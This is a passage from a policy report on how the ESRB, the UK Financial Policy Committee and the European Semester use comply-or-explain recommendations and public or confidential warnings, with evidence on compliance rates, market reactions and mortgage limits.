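That comes to 95 of 97, or 98%. Dierick wrote about both warnings and recommendations, but the ESRB grades compliance only with recommendations.

The rate also counts cases where an explanation for inaction was accepted. In the assessment of foreign-currency lending, accepted explanations were so common that fewer than 60% of the grades on the separate parts can reflect any action, good or bad.

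Grades can also be out of date when they appear. The ESRB moved the deadline for reports on its recommendation about sharing information on bank branches from the end of 2023 to June 2025, but still assessed only what authorities had done by the end of 2023 (ESRB, 2026). The grades in the 2026 report therefore show how well authorities had complied more than two years earlier.

A more basic difficulty is that addressees help decide what the ESRB will ask of them, because most of the General Board's voters come from bodies or countries that can receive a recommendation. Suppose 27 authorities vote on a common mortgage limit. Eight already cap loans at 80% of the home's value, 12 cap them at 90%, and seven have no cap. A proposal for an 80% cap would require 19 of them to change their rules, so it fails. A 90% cap would require only seven to change, so it passes. Two years later 25 of the 27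 comply, a rate of 93%, but only five have changed their rules.

High compliance is weak evidence of influence, because a board could also achieve it by asking only for what most of its members already did. A better measure would be the number of authorities that changed their rules after a recommendation, excluding those that had already planned to.

Authorities may comply more readily with requests they helped to write. The housing recommendations partly test this, because ministers and parliaments, who have no votes on the board, controlled many of the measures. Only four of the first six countries were fully or largely compliant in the first full report, and the clearest refusal came from the Dutch government. These results fit that idea, but limits on mortgages are also harder to introduce than new data definitions, so the lower grades may have little to do with who voted.

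Easy recommendations can still be useful. In the example, the 90% cap might stop 20 authorities from loosening their rules in the next boom. Assessors would struggle to detect this benefit, because the authorities would be doing the same as before.

### National committees with the power to recommend

National committees provide better evidence on policy because there are more of them and their powers vary. Edge and Liang (2020) studied 58 countries in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*. By 2017, 47 of them had a multi-agency financial stability committee, up from 12 before the 2008 crisis.

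Edge and Liang looked at which countries had used the countercyclical capital buffer. Authorities raise this buffer when risks build up during a boom and release it in a downturn, so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Like mortgage limits, it has immediate costs and uncertain benefits. That makes it a good test of what Schammo (2019), in *Inaction in macro-prudential supervision*, calls "inaction bias", the supposed tendency of authorities to do nothing rather than use such tools.

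Edge and Liang put 13 committees in their strongest group, all with a formal legal basis, a single chair, a voting process and some way to prompt action. Only the British and French committees could set the buffer themselves. The other 11 had only comply-or-explain powers, which makes them the closest national equivalents of the ESRB.

The main analysis covered 54 countries from 2015 to 2019, of which 14 had used the buffer by the end. Edge and Liang estimated the probability that a country would have a buffer above zero, allowing for credit growth, economic growth, inflation and the cost of any banking crisis in 2007 or 2008. With everything else at its average, they got these results:

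| Type of committee | Probability of using the buffer | With faster credit growth |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 21% | 50% |
| Weakest | 7% | 18% |

Countries with strong committees used the buffer more often than others, and their use of it also rose more when credit grew faster. Faster credit growth here means growth one standard deviation above the average in each of the two preceding years.

The result is less certain for committees that can only recommend. When Edge and Liang removed Britain and France from the strongest group, the estimated probability fell only slightly, to 18%, but the statistical evidence became weak. The t-statistic, which compares an estimated effect with its margin of error, was 1.63, and researchers usually look for about 2.

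Direct power seems to matter more. The probability was 45% to 50% where a committee or finance ministry set the buffer, or where a committee formally advised on it, and 13% to 18% where a central bank or bank supervisor was in charge. Formal advice had no statistically significant effect when Edge and Liang examined it separately. They suggest that bodies new to the job had to set up a regular process for assessing risk, while existing supervisors could carry on much as before.

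Countries that suffered badly in 2008 might both create strong committees and raise buffers, without the committees affecting the buffers. Edge and Liang partly address this by allowing for the cost of past crises. They also found that strong committees made no difference to the extra capital that countries require from their most important banks, where international rules leave little discretion. If strong committees were just a sign of a cautious country, these requirements might have been higher too, so the finding is weak evidence against that explanation.

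Larger committees were also less likely to use the buffer. A strong committee of two agencies had a 50% probability of using it, compared with 12% for a strong committee of five. Countries whose committees had more than three agencies were generally less likely to use it than countries that gave the job to a single agency. These results are not encouraging for a board with 37 votes, but the largest committee in the study had nine agencies, so they can't be applied to such a board with confidence.

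Most of the 47 committees had no powers. Edge and Liang think politicians created most of them for symbolic reasons, to show voters that they were responding to the crisis. If so, politicians could create a committee instead of acting, and each agency on it might wait for another to act first.

*Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2022), the published version of the study, again found that countries with stronger committees were more likely to raise the buffer. It did not test mortgage limits, which some people consider more intrusive than capital rules and which may need even stronger committees.

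### How bank shares react to official reports

Many central banks publish a financial stability report, usually twice a year, assessing risks to the financial system. Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2011), in *Central bank communication on financial stability*, collected 367 of these reports and 768 speeches and interviews by central bank governors, covering 37 central banks from 1996 to September 2009. Software scored each text for optimism by counting certain kinds of words, and the researchers then compared financial share prices with a statistical model's predictions.

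On average, shares moved in the direction of the report's tone. The difference from the prediction was 0.27% on the day of publication and 1.6% after 50 trading days. But this average combines optimistic and pessimistic reports, and only the pessimistic ones resemble warnings:

| Tone of report | Difference after 4 trading days | After 50 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | −0.73% | −0.11% | +0.62% |
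| Neutral | +0.12% | +1.46% | +2.66% |
| Optimistic | +0.37% | +2.97% | +2.87% |

None of the three average differences after pessimistic reports was statistically significant. Shares do seem to have reacted briefly, because they beat the model's prediction over the first four days after only 39% of these reports, significantly fewer than half. The later gains after optimistic reports are hard to attribute to the reports' tone, since shares did almost as well in the 60 days after neutral ones.

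Share prices became slightly less volatile after pessimistic reports, possibly because the reports reduced uncertainty. But volatility had been unusually high beforehand, so it might have fallen without them, as the share of risky mortgages did in countries A and B.

The speeches are a real example of selection. In the 20 trading days before a governor spoke about financial stability, financial shares had fallen by an average of 2.2%, compared with a rise of 0.9% before ordinary days. They kept falling after the speech, but by less than the model predicted. Anyone who looked only at prices after the speech might blame the governor for a decline that had begun earlier.

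Born and colleagues also found that the reports grew steadily more optimistic after 2000, and that this optimism peaked in early 2006. The tone then darkened before the crisis began in 2007, but for most of the boom the reports contained little alarm for investors to react to.

Later evidence from Britain gives less support to the idea that reports move markets. *Have FSRs got news for you?* (Harris, Karadotchev and colleagues, 2019) examined share prices and the cost of insuring against default for 73 listed banks and other financial firms when the Bank of England published its financial stability reports. On average, publication brought no unusual returns. Both the tone of the reports and the policies in them were predictable, so investors may already have learned any useful information from other sources and taken it into account.

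An ESRB warning might cause a stronger reaction because investors do not know in advance when one will come. The decision to issue a warning therefore gives them new information, just as a governor's decision to speak does.

Investors seem to respond to unexpected policy action. *The effects of macroprudential policy announcements on systemic risk*, a study by Bank of England researchers, found that when announced policy was tighter than investors had expected, their perception of systemic risk fell substantially for several months. A warning could have a similar effect if it led to such a policy, but the study does not show that a warning alone would.

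Share prices are also weak evidence of how lenders respond to a warning. A bank whose shares fall after a warning may become more careful with mortgages, or it may take more risk to restore its profits. Researchers would need data on the bank's lending to tell which it did.

### How savers react when they read a warning

Beutel, Metiu and Stockerl (2021) avoided the selection problem in *Toothless tiger with claws?* by giving a central bank's warning about financial stability to randomly chosen people and comparing them with others who had not received it.

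People who read the warning thought a financial crisis was more likely and wanted fewer risky assets. They expected lower returns and a greater chance of large losses. They also chose to put a smaller share of their savings in riskier banks. This is much stronger causal evidence than the stock market studies provide, because the two groups should have differed only by chance before one of them read the warning.

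Outside an experiment, however, a warning first has to reach people. Suppose it leads each reader to move 5% of their savings out of shares, but only one saver in 100 reads it. If all savers have the same amount, they will move just 0.05% of total savings. News coverage could bring the warning more readers, but journalists may shorten it or change its emphasis.

The experiment also tested decisions about investments and deposits, whereas the ESRB's housing warnings concern mortgages. A saver can move money between banks in minutes, but a family that needs somewhere to live may take out a large mortgage even if it believes the warning, particularly if renting is expensive. People who become more afraid of a crisis may still not support a mortgage limit that would stop them from buying a home.

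Even a successful public warning could have mixed results. If savers avoid riskier banks, those banks have a reason to become safer, but too many savers withdrawing their money at once could cause the crisis they fear.

### What can be claimed about each effect

There is reasonable evidence that countries with stronger committees take policy action more often, but much weaker evidence that comply-or-explain powers are the reason. Measures have followed the ESRB's warnings and recommendations, but this does not show that the ESRB caused mortgage limits to spread across Europe, and a high compliance rate does not prove its influence. The ESRB could make future claims about its influence easier to test by publishing, with each warning, a list of the measures the country had already planned.

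The effect of a warning depends partly on which policy it prompts. Tereanu, Behn and colleagues (2022), like Dierick, concluded that borrower-based measures restrain a boom more than capital requirements do. A country that responds to a warning only by raising capital buffers may therefore be better prepared for a housing crash without making one less likely.

Pessimistic reports may cause bank share prices to fall briefly, but there is no good evidence of a lasting fall. The studies do not support any claim about how much banks lend or to whom.

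A central bank's warning can change what members of the public believe and how they want to invest, at least when researchers show it to them. This is not enough to conclude that ESRB warnings have changed how much Europeans borrow to buy homes.

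## Publishing a warning or keeping it confidential

A warning can influence savers, investors or voters only if they see it. Article 18 of the founding regulation lets the General Board decide case by case whether to publish a warning.

### What Article 18 requires

Before publishing a warning, the board must approve this by a two-thirds vote and inform the Council early enough for ministers to react, although they cannot veto publication. It must also tell the addressees beforehand, but the regulation sets no minimum notice.

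In the early years, the notice to the Council became a consultation. Constâncio, Ingves and Sapir (2013), who all sat on the board, described the procedure in *Contribution to the Review of the ESRB*. The Council usually had ten working days to react, and the board then took three to five days to vote in writing on publication, so about three weeks passed between adoption and publication. In five consultations, the Council agreed every time without comment and asked for more time only once.

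The three wanted the board to decide on adoption and publication together, then wait at least ten calendar days in case the Council objected. Lawmakers left this part of Article 18 unchanged in 2019. The board can still combine the two decisions, and according to the ESRB it did so with its first housing warnings.

The duty to act or explain also covers confidential recommendations, whose addressees must keep the text secret. The Parliament cannot hold a hearing on a poor response to one, but the ESRB's chair must meet the leaders of the Parliament's economic committee behind closed doors at least twice a year and could raise the matter there.

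Keeping a warning confidential can make it harder for the addressee to act. A finance minister who wants to cap mortgages can cite a public warning when voters complain, but if the warning is confidential, the minister has to defend an unpopular limit without mentioning the experts who prompted it.

### What the board has published

The board's first warnings were secret. It sent two as letters to heads of state and finance ministers in July and September 2011, during the euro area's debt crisis. According to Constâncio and colleagues, the September letter described the crisis as systemic.

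The ESRB kept the letters confidential but made their main conclusion public. In a statement the same month, *European Systemic Risk Board Meeting*, it said that risks to the EU financial system had "increased considerably". In October its chair, Jean-Claude Trichet, told the European Parliament that the crisis had "reached a systemic dimension", according to the ESRB's text of his speech.

The first public warnings came in November 2016, almost six years after the board began work. The ESRB's list gives these dates:

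| Subject | Adopted | Published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, eight countries | 22 September 2016 | 28 November 2016 | 67 |
| Housing, five countries | 27 June 2019 | 23 September 2019 | 88 |
| Housing, five countries | 2 December 2021 | 11 February 2022 | 71 |
| The EU financial system | 22 September 2022 | 29 September 2022 | 7 |
| Cyber risks from frontier AI models | 25 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 12 |

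Governments used the long gaps before the housing warnings to prepare their replies. The one-week gap in 2022 was too short for the old ten-working-day consultation, so the Council must have either had less time or been notified before the vote.

Outsiders cannot tell how many confidential warnings the board has issued since 2011, because its annual report need only cover the warnings and recommendations it has decided to make public. As of March 2013, the board had not issued a confidential emergency warning to the Council, despite the severity of the debt crisis.

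The ESRB's *Warning on vulnerabilities in the Union financial system* (2022) identified three severe risks. Companies and households might struggle with their debts as energy prices and interest rates rose, asset prices might fall sharply, and a weaker economy might damage banks. The board feared that these could happen together and worsen one another. It also wanted private firms to prepare. For example, it called on banks to test their capital plans against severe scenarios. A confidential letter to supervisors could not have reached all those firms directly.

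In an ESRB speech from December 2022, carried by the press-release distributor Public (2022), the speaker called this warning the first general one the board had published, which is consistent with the secret letters of 2011. EU officials were cautioned about the risk of issuing it, according to EUobserver's *EU officials were warned of risk over issuing financial warning*. About a year later, Lagarde said that the worst case might not have materialised but that contagion could still re-emerge, PostTrade 360 reported.

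### The case for secrecy

**A warning about a bank can start a run on it.** If depositors learn that a bank is in trouble, they may all withdraw their money at once and cause it to fail. The board avoided public warnings in 2011 and 2012 partly because it feared alarming investors who were already nervous. It also did not ask the Council to declare an emergency, partly because investors might find out.

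The best objection to a secret warning is that it may leak. Several EU institutions receive copies, and the General Board had 67 members when the European Commission's *Report on the mission and organisation of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2014) appeared. Many of the people the Commission consulted thought the board's size made it harder to share sensitive information. A leak could start the same run before the authorities had prepared a response, and people who heard early could withdraw their money before everyone else.

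The need for candour is a reason to keep the board's discussions private, but a much weaker reason to hide the resulting warning. A central bank governor may hesitate to call a neighbouring country's banks weak if the remark will be in the newspapers the next day, but the board's meetings are already confidential.

The argument for private discussion has limits. The European Banking Authority refused to release voting records on two decisions, claiming that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. The European Ombudsman found the authority's reasons insufficient, and the authority agreed to publish documents on both decisions. In the preliminary assessment, the Ombudsman argued that secrecy could leave board members open to pressure and the public unable to hold them to account.

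Members who expect a warning to be published may still weaken its wording. Holding separate votes on adoption and publication helps, because a simple majority can adopt a blunt text without committing the board to publish it.

Supervisors might plausibly share more data if warnings were kept confidential, but the ESRB's early experience gives this little support. Constâncio and colleagues reported that the board always got the data it asked for, but often after long delays, even though its experts signed confidentiality declarations and used encryption and isolated computer networks. More secrecy might therefore not have helped much. The board can also publish its conclusions while protecting data on individual banks, since the regulation already requires it to disclose such data only in a form that does not identify the banks. A supervisor might still withhold data because it expects the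 conclusions to be embarrassing, but that is a poor reason to keep the conclusions from the public.

### The case for publicity

**Publication puts pressure on the addressee.** In the 2010 recitals, European Union lawmakers wrote that disclosure can help encourage compliance "in certain circumstances". Publication is the ESRB's only sanction, so it matters more to the ESRB than to a regulator that can impose fines.

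However, the public may side with the addressee, so publicity is more useful when the people who would benefit from the remedy know that they would. The Dutch government refused to lower its mortgage limit, citing the interests of first-time buyers, and a public argument with central bankers in Frankfurt might have won it votes.

Publishing a warning gives everyone the same information at the same time. If it stays confidential, ministers, central bankers and their staff know about it, and a bank with good contacts may find out too, but ordinary savers don't. Savers may still be slower to act on a published warning, since a fund can sell its shares within seconds, while a saver may not hear the news until that evening. In a run, publication also means that more people try to sell or withdraw their money at once.

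**A public record helps to assign blame later.** After a crash, a minister who received a public warning cannot easily claim that nobody saw it coming. However, a board worried about its own reputation may start warning about everything. Constâncio and colleagues wanted the board to use recommendations sparingly to preserve their impact, and the same applies to warnings. A record also doesn't require immediate publication. The review by Constâncio and colleagues disclosed the existence of the 2011 letters less than two years later, when much of the market panic had passed.

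### When publication backfires

Suppose a bank has €1.5 billion in cash and €9.5 billion in sound loans, and owes its depositors €10 billion. That leaves €1 billion of capital. A board publishes a warning that the bank is short of cash, and depositors withdraw €5 billion within days. The bank uses all its cash and has to raise the other €3.5 billion by selling loans in a hurry at 70% of their value. It sells €5 billion of loans and loses €1.5 billion, which is more than its capital, so a bank that was solvent before the warning is now insolvent.

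Each depositor behaved sensibly, because those last in the queue might get nothing. The warning was accurate, so better analysis would not have prevented the harm.

Suppose the board publicly warns that households are borrowing too much to buy homes. A family cannot repay its mortgage overnight, and most buyers need weeks or months to complete a purchase. Some may rush to borrow before a limit on borrowing takes effect, but the authorities can see this and respond. Buyers who believe the warning may borrow less, and lenders may become more careful, which would reduce the risk.

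The difference suggests that publication backfires when the audience can bring about the harm faster than someone can prevent it. If a central bank lends the bank €3.5 billion on the first day, the bank does not have to sell its loans at a loss. The board could then publish the warning with much less danger, ideally after the central bank's loan is in place.

Whether to publish a warning can also depend on how far the danger has developed. In its questions and answers on the 2016 warnings, the ESRB explained that household debt and overvaluation take years to build up, but that a shock can quickly turn them into defaults and falling prices. A public warning at the top of a boom, when lenders are already nervous, could be that shock, which is another reason to warn early.

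The 2022 warning is a harder case, because one of the risks it described was a sharp fall in asset prices, which investors could have caused by selling. But the board did not single out a bank or a country, so the warning gave investors little specific to react to. The board had also voiced similar concerns in March and June, and the warning began by describing the financial system as resilient so far. The worst case did not follow, which is encouraging, but one episode is not enough to show that such warnings are safe.

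### Two kinds of news about an AI model

Suppose experts discover that a publicly available AI model can find and exploit a flaw in software that many hospitals use. If they publish the finding, attackers can try to exploit the flaw the same night. The model's provider may need two weeks to add a safeguard, and some hospitals may need months to update their software. This case resembles that of the bank short of cash, so the experts should first tell the provider, the software's maker and the authorities in private.

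Secrecy loses its value if attackers already know about the capability, because it then mainly stops hospitals from finding out. It is also less useful when anyone can download the model. The provider cannot recall those copies, so hospitals have to protect themselves, and there are too many hospitals for a confidential warning to stay secret for long. The experts would do better to publish an early warning that describes the danger and the available protection but not the method of attack.

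Publication is usually the better choice in the other case, where a provider releases models without finishing its own safety tests. This is closer to the mortgage boom. Most readers cannot use the news to carry out an attack. Customers may leave, and investors and journalists may ask questions, which gives the provider a reason to do the tests. If the experts are wrong, the provider could lose business unfairly, but the experts can reduce that risk by letting it respond first and publishing its reply.

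However, publicizing some weak practices would help attackers. If a provider has left the files that make up its model on a badly protected server, a public warning would show thieves where to look. The experts should therefore give more weight to what a reader could do with the news before the provider fixes the problem than to whether the news concerns a model or a company.

### Between secrecy and publication

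**Delayed publication** gives the addressee time to fix the problem. The ESRB has delayed publishing its housing warnings and recommendations, and Germany and Austria both announced new measures before it published its recommendations to them in 2022. Security researchers also often give a software maker a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it. The delay should depend on how long the repair takes, but it needs a final date so that the addressee can't keep asking for more time. For a dangerous capability in a downloadable model, that date may have to come before every user is safe.

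**A public notice with a confidential annex** lets the public know that a danger exists without giving attackers or depositors the details. The ESRB came close to this in September 2011 with its public statement and secret letter. Constâncio and colleagues later suggested attaching a "sanitised" version of the Secretariat's risk presentation to the board's press releases.

Readers will guess what a notice leaves out. If regulators publish a notice that one of a country's three large banks is short of cash, depositors may withdraw their money from all three. An alert about an unnamed AI model has the same problem when only a few companies make equally capable models. The notice must keep the confidential details hidden but give people enough information to protect themselves, and sometimes no wording will do both.

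**Publishing a warning only if the addressee doesn't respond** gives the addressee a reason to respond, since doing so keeps the warning confidential. Experts could tell a regulator in confidence that a provider has not run certain safety tests, then publish the warning if the regulator has not answered within 30 days. An empty reply should not be enough to prevent publication, so someone independent of the regulator would have to judge whether the reply has substance.

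Article 18 does not provide for automatic publication if the addressee fails to respond by a deadline, though a case-by-case decision could probably include such a condition. The board should vote on the condition at the start, because if it needed another two-thirds vote after the deadline, the addressee could stay silent and hope that enough members changed their minds. The threat also works only if publication would be safe. A regulator that knows the experts will never publish instructions for an attack has no reason to fear the deadline, so this method suits warnings about missing safety tests much better than warnings about a dangerous capability.

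## Other comply-or-explain systems: the UK Financial Policy Committee and the European Semester

The ESRB's act-or-explain duty is a variant of an older rule for British companies. In December 1992 a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code on how companies should run their boards. It was two pages long and, according to AB magazine, the world's first comply-or-explain governance code. Under one provision, a company should have at least three non-executive directors (board members who do not manage the business) on its audit committee.

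The Cadbury committee's code was voluntary, but the London Stock Exchange required listed companies to state whether they complied and to give reasons if they did not. IPE quotes the committee's view that "a voluntary code coupled with disclosure" would be more effective than a statutory one. The committee was counting on pressure from shareholders. A new code replaced Cadbury's in 1998, according to Lexis Web's *Codes of Practice*, but the Cambridge Judge Business School describes comply or explain as the cornerstone of British corporate governance.

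If a small company has only two non-executive directors on its audit committee and explains that a third would cost too much, shareholders who find this reasonable don't have to act. Those who don't can vote against the directors or sell their shares. No separate body has to assess the explanation, because its readers own the company and may lose money if the accounts are wrong.

A public authority has no shareholders to judge its explanations. When the Dutch finance ministry refused to lower its mortgage limit, the ESRB could not respond by selling shares, as an investor could, and few of the people a housing crash would hurt were likely to read a compliance report. When one public body explains itself to another, someone therefore has to judge the reasons on the public's behalf. Shareholders aren't ideal judges either, because a fund that owns shares in 500 companies will read few explanations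 closely, and a bank's shareholders may welcome a risk if taxpayers would bear most of the loss.

### The Financial Policy Committee's powers

Britain applied comply-or-explain to its financial regulators in 2013. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for systemic risk, and two regulators write and enforce most of the rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank, supervises banks, building societies and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat customers, and supervises lenders that the PRA does not.

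According to the Bank of England's *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*, the Committee has 12 voting members: six Bank executives, the head of the FCA and five external members. A Treasury official attends without a vote. One of the Bank executives runs the PRA, so the heads of both regulators sit on the Committee that makes recommendations to the FCA and PRA.

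The UK Financial Policy Committee gets its powers from the *Bank of England Act 1998*, as Parliament amended it in 2012. The Committee can make an ordinary recommendation to anyone, including the Treasury or a private company, whereas the ESRB's regulation lists no companies as addressees. The Act does not require recipients of an ordinary recommendation to reply.

Section 9Q lets the Committee make recommendations to the PRA and FCA about how they use their powers. Unlike the ESRB, the Committee can choose whether the comply-or-explain duty applies. If it states that the duty applies, the regulator must act "as soon as reasonably practicable" or tell the Committee in writing how far it has not acted and why. The regulator must also explain publicly, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee*.

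The Committee can also give the two regulators binding directions under section 9H, but only for types of measure that the Treasury has specified in an order. *Directions to FCA or PRA requiring macro-prudential measures* (1998) allows a direction to cover all firms or a class of firms, but not one named firm. The Committee cannot dictate the method or the deadline, but it can recommend both on a comply-or-explain basis. It has used a direction for the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, regardless of how safe those exposures seem.

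Under the *Financial Services Act 2012*, the Committee must itself give reasons if it does not intend to follow a recommendation from the Treasury. The Treasury must publish the Committee's reply and lay it before Parliament.

### The 2014 limit on large mortgages

In June 2014, British house prices were rising much faster than earnings. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meetings 17 and 25 June 2014* (2014), Committee members disagreed about how much banks might lose directly on mortgages, but agreed that heavily indebted households could cut their spending sharply after a shock and so damage the whole economy.

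The Committee focused on loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income. A household earning £40,000 a year could borrow £180,000 at that multiple. Over 25 years at 4% interest, it would pay about £950 a month, or 29% of its income before tax. At 7% it would pay about £1,270, or 38%. Before the financial crisis, households that spent more than about 40% of their income on mortgage payments were more likely to struggle.

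About 10% of new mortgages were this large, and the Committee estimated that the share would reach 15% if the housing market developed as the Bank expected. It recommended that the PRA and FCA limit these loans to 15% of each lender's new mortgages. The limit was meant to restrict lending only if the boom went further than forecast.

Members did not want to ban these loans, because a large mortgage can suit a young borrower whose income is likely to rise. Some preferred a higher multiple with a tighter limit on the share of loans above it. Others wanted a lower multiple, since many households borrowing just under a high threshold could still harm the economy. The Committee also exempted lenders with less than £100 million of new mortgages a year. The exemption spared about 75 small institutions, but the limit still covered nearly 99% of lending.

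The regulators moved quickly, and the limit took effect on 1 October, 14 weeks after the Committee adopted its recommendation. The Committee agreed its intended policy on 17 June, heard the views of the PRA's board and the FCA, and formally adopted the recommendation on 25 June. The PRA consulted until the end of August, according to the Bank of England's *BoE consults on implementation of loan to income ratio limit* (2014). Its board confirmed the rule on 30 September, and the FCA issued guidance for the lenders it supervised, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee statement from its policy meeting, 26 September 2014* (2014).

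The comply-or-explain duty may not have applied here, because it takes effect only if the Committee invokes it, and the recommendation's wording does not mention it. Either way, the regulators did what the Committee wanted, so they had nothing to explain.

At the same meeting, the Committee recommended directly to mortgage lenders that they check whether borrowers could still pay if the Bank's interest rate rose by three percentage points. Lenders did not have to reply to the Committee, but the FCA had changed its rules that May to require them to take account of the Committee's advice on this test. The FCA's binding rule thus gave the Committee's advice legal weight. The Committee later withdrew the test.

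### The 2025 revision

The mortgage limit lasted 11 years with small changes. By then, lenders covered by it were making about 850,000 new mortgages a year on average, of which 76,000 were at or above 4.5 times income, according to figures from the Bank of England (2026). That is 9%, well below the 15% limit, which would have allowed over 50,000 more of these loans each year.

In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 June 2025* (2025), the Committee gave two reasons for the gap. Some lenders did not want many large loans, while others wanted more than the rule allowed. Most lenders also stayed below 15% to avoid breaching the limit by accident. The Committee kept the 15% limit for the market as a whole but asked the regulators to let individual lenders exceed it.

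For example, one lender makes 100,000 mortgages a year, 5% of them large. Another makes 50,000 and wants 25% of them to be large. Under the old rule, the second lender had to stop at 7,500 large loans, and the two lenders together made 12,500, or 8% of their total. Under the new approach, the second lender alone can make 12,500 large loans, which brings the combined share to 12%.

In the Bank of England's *High loan to income lending* (2026), the regulators proposed that if the market goes over 15%, lenders above 15% should cut their excess by a set fraction each quarter. With a fraction of one fifth, a lender at 25% would fall to 23% in the first quarter and 21.4% in the second. In July 2025, the regulators had already let lenders apply for exemptions from the old limit. They settled the permanent policy in the second half of 2026, and the PRA will publish the market-wide share every quarter,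 according to the FCA's *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios*.

In an October 2026 letter, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (HM Treasury, 2026), the government welcomed the change and asked the Committee to consider how the mortgage limit could do more to support home ownership without harming financial stability. Such letters let the government formally put its case to the experts and get a published answer.

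The Committee has had less success where regulators could not act alone. In March 2023 it recommended that the Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pension schemes, should have a remit to consider financial stability. The recommendation was still outstanding in June 2025. The Pensions Regulator has no seat on the Committee and cannot change its own statutory objectives.

### The European Semester

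The European Semester is the EU's annual cycle for coordinating economic and budget policy. In autumn the European Commission sets out priorities for the year. In spring it publishes a report on each country, and governments report on their own plans. The Commission then proposes a few recommendations for each country on matters such as pensions, taxes, labour markets and public debt. National ministers in the Council can amend them before adopting them, usually in July.

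Since 2011, the Council has been expected under EU rules to generally follow the Commission's proposals or explain publicly why it has not. This makes it harder for ministers to weaken the recommendations addressed to one another's countries. Governments report each year on their reforms but, unlike recipients of ESRB recommendations, do not have to justify each failure to act.

The Commission grades progress as none, limited, some, substantial or full. It has no grade for a government that gives good reasons for doing nothing.

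The European Court of Auditors' *European Semester* (2020) reports that countries fully or substantially carried out only about a quarter of the recommendations from 2011 to 2018 and made limited or no progress on almost a third. The auditors looked closely at Austria, Belgium, Finland, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands, according to Agence Europe's *Member states are not complying fully enough with country-specific recommendations*.

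In early 2020 the Commission reported at least some progress on about two thirds of the recommendations since 2011, in a summary reproduced in EU Monitor's *Winter Package puts competitive sustainability at the heart of the European Semester*. Its figure is more favourable than the auditors' because it includes the roughly two fifths of recommendations on which countries had made "some progress", which the auditors excluded from theirs.

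The European Court of Auditors faulted the Commission as well as governments in *The European Semester* (2020). It found that the Commission had made too few recommendations on poverty and research in certain countries. It also wanted the Commission to monitor implementation better and give governments written feedback on their annual reform programmes. Governments have less reason to keep preparing these reports carefully if nobody responds to them.

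### Recovery money from 2021

The European Court of Auditors also called for a stronger link between EU funds and the recommendations. The EU's pandemic recovery fund, the Recovery and Resilience Facility, soon provided one. It offered countries up to €672.5 billion in grants and loans, in 2018 prices. To get the money, a government had to write a plan of investments and reforms that addressed all or a significant part of the problems identified in the recommendations it had received. The Commission assessed the plan and the Council approved it.

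For instance, a recommendation to make courts faster could become a commitment to pass a particular law by June and hire 500 judges by the following year. The Commission paid in instalments as countries met these milestones and targets, and could withhold part of a payment if they missed some.

The condition on reforms left governments some choice, because a plan did not have to address every recommendation. A government could promise reforms it already wanted and leave out the ones it had been avoiding. Paying for those reforms might speed them up, but it would also make the EU look more influential than it was.

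Countries whose grants were small relative to their economies also had less incentive to accept unpopular reforms. A large grant did not guarantee quick results, however. In December 2022 the Council approved Hungary's plan but required the country to meet 27 conditions, mostly on corruption and the courts, before receiving regular payments. Three years later those payments had not begun.

There is also a democratic objection. A government can agree to a pension reform in return for money that its successor will need, and the successor must then keep the promise, renegotiate it or lose the funds. Defenders can answer that national governments wrote the plans and elected ministers approved them. That reply is fair for the government that signed, but weaker for voters who later chose a different policy.

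Finally, a country may meet a milestone just by passing a law. Courts can remain slow even after a country hires the promised judges. It is also hard to tell how many reforms the money caused, because governments were recovering from the pandemic and had more to spend. Under the fund's rules, countries must meet milestones by the end of August 2026 and payments must be made by the end of December, so this incentive is temporary.

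### The three systems compared

| | ESRB | Financial Policy Committee | European Semester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | General Board, mostly central bankers | Committee of Bank executives, outsiders and the FCA's head | Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
| Who must answer | Every addressee of a recommendation | PRA and FCA, if the Committee invokes the duty | Governments report annually but need not justify each failure to act |
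| By when | Deadline in the recommendation | As soon as reasonably practicable | Next annual report; set dates for reforms in recovery plans |
| Who judges the answer | ESRB, using assessors from its member institutions | The Committee | Commission |
| What is public | Recommendations the board votes to publish, with a summary of compliance | Meeting records, outstanding recommendations and reasons for refusal | Recommendations and progress reports |
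| What follows refusal | Confidential notice to EU institutions; possible hearing if the recommendation was public | Public explanation; possible binding direction if the Treasury has authorised the tool | Usually a repeated recommendation; possible loss of recovery money; fines in principle under some budget and economic rules |

### Why the records differ

About 98% of addressees received one of the top two grades in the ESRB's published assessments, compared with about a quarter of recommendations in the Semester. Much of that gap comes from how the two systems count. The ESRB grades each addressee on a whole recommendation and gives the top grade for inaction that is well justified, while the Commission grades only progress on each recommendation. If governments fully or substantially carried out 25 of 100 Semester recommendations and had good reasons for not acting on another 20, an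 ESRB-style count would rise from 25 to 45, still far below the ESRB's rate.

The best-supported explanation for the rest is whether the addressee can act on its own. The PRA could write a mortgage rule in 14 weeks, but most Semester recommendations need ministers, parliaments and often the consent of people who will lose money. The same pattern appears within each expert body's record. The Committee got its mortgage limit quickly but was still waiting for a new remit for the Pensions Regulator after two years. Supervisors that could act alone were also often faster to follow the ESRB's housing advice. Comparisons within one body are more informative than the overall rates, because the experts and their powers of persuasion stay roughly the same.

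This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because recommendations that need a parliament to act also tend to be harder to carry out. Cutting pensions, for example, would be difficult even for a regulator with the legal power to do it. To separate the effect of needing a parliament from the effect of difficulty, researchers would need similar requests that went to a regulator in one country and a parliament in another. Mortgage limits come closest, but there are few cases and the housing markets differ.

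Shared membership probably helps the Committee as well. The heads of both regulators sit on it, and in 2014 it consulted both regulators before adopting the mortgage limit. A regulator that objected could have said so then, and the public would have seen a softer recommendation instead of a refusal. Quick compliance is therefore weak evidence of the Committee's influence, as it is of the ESRB's.

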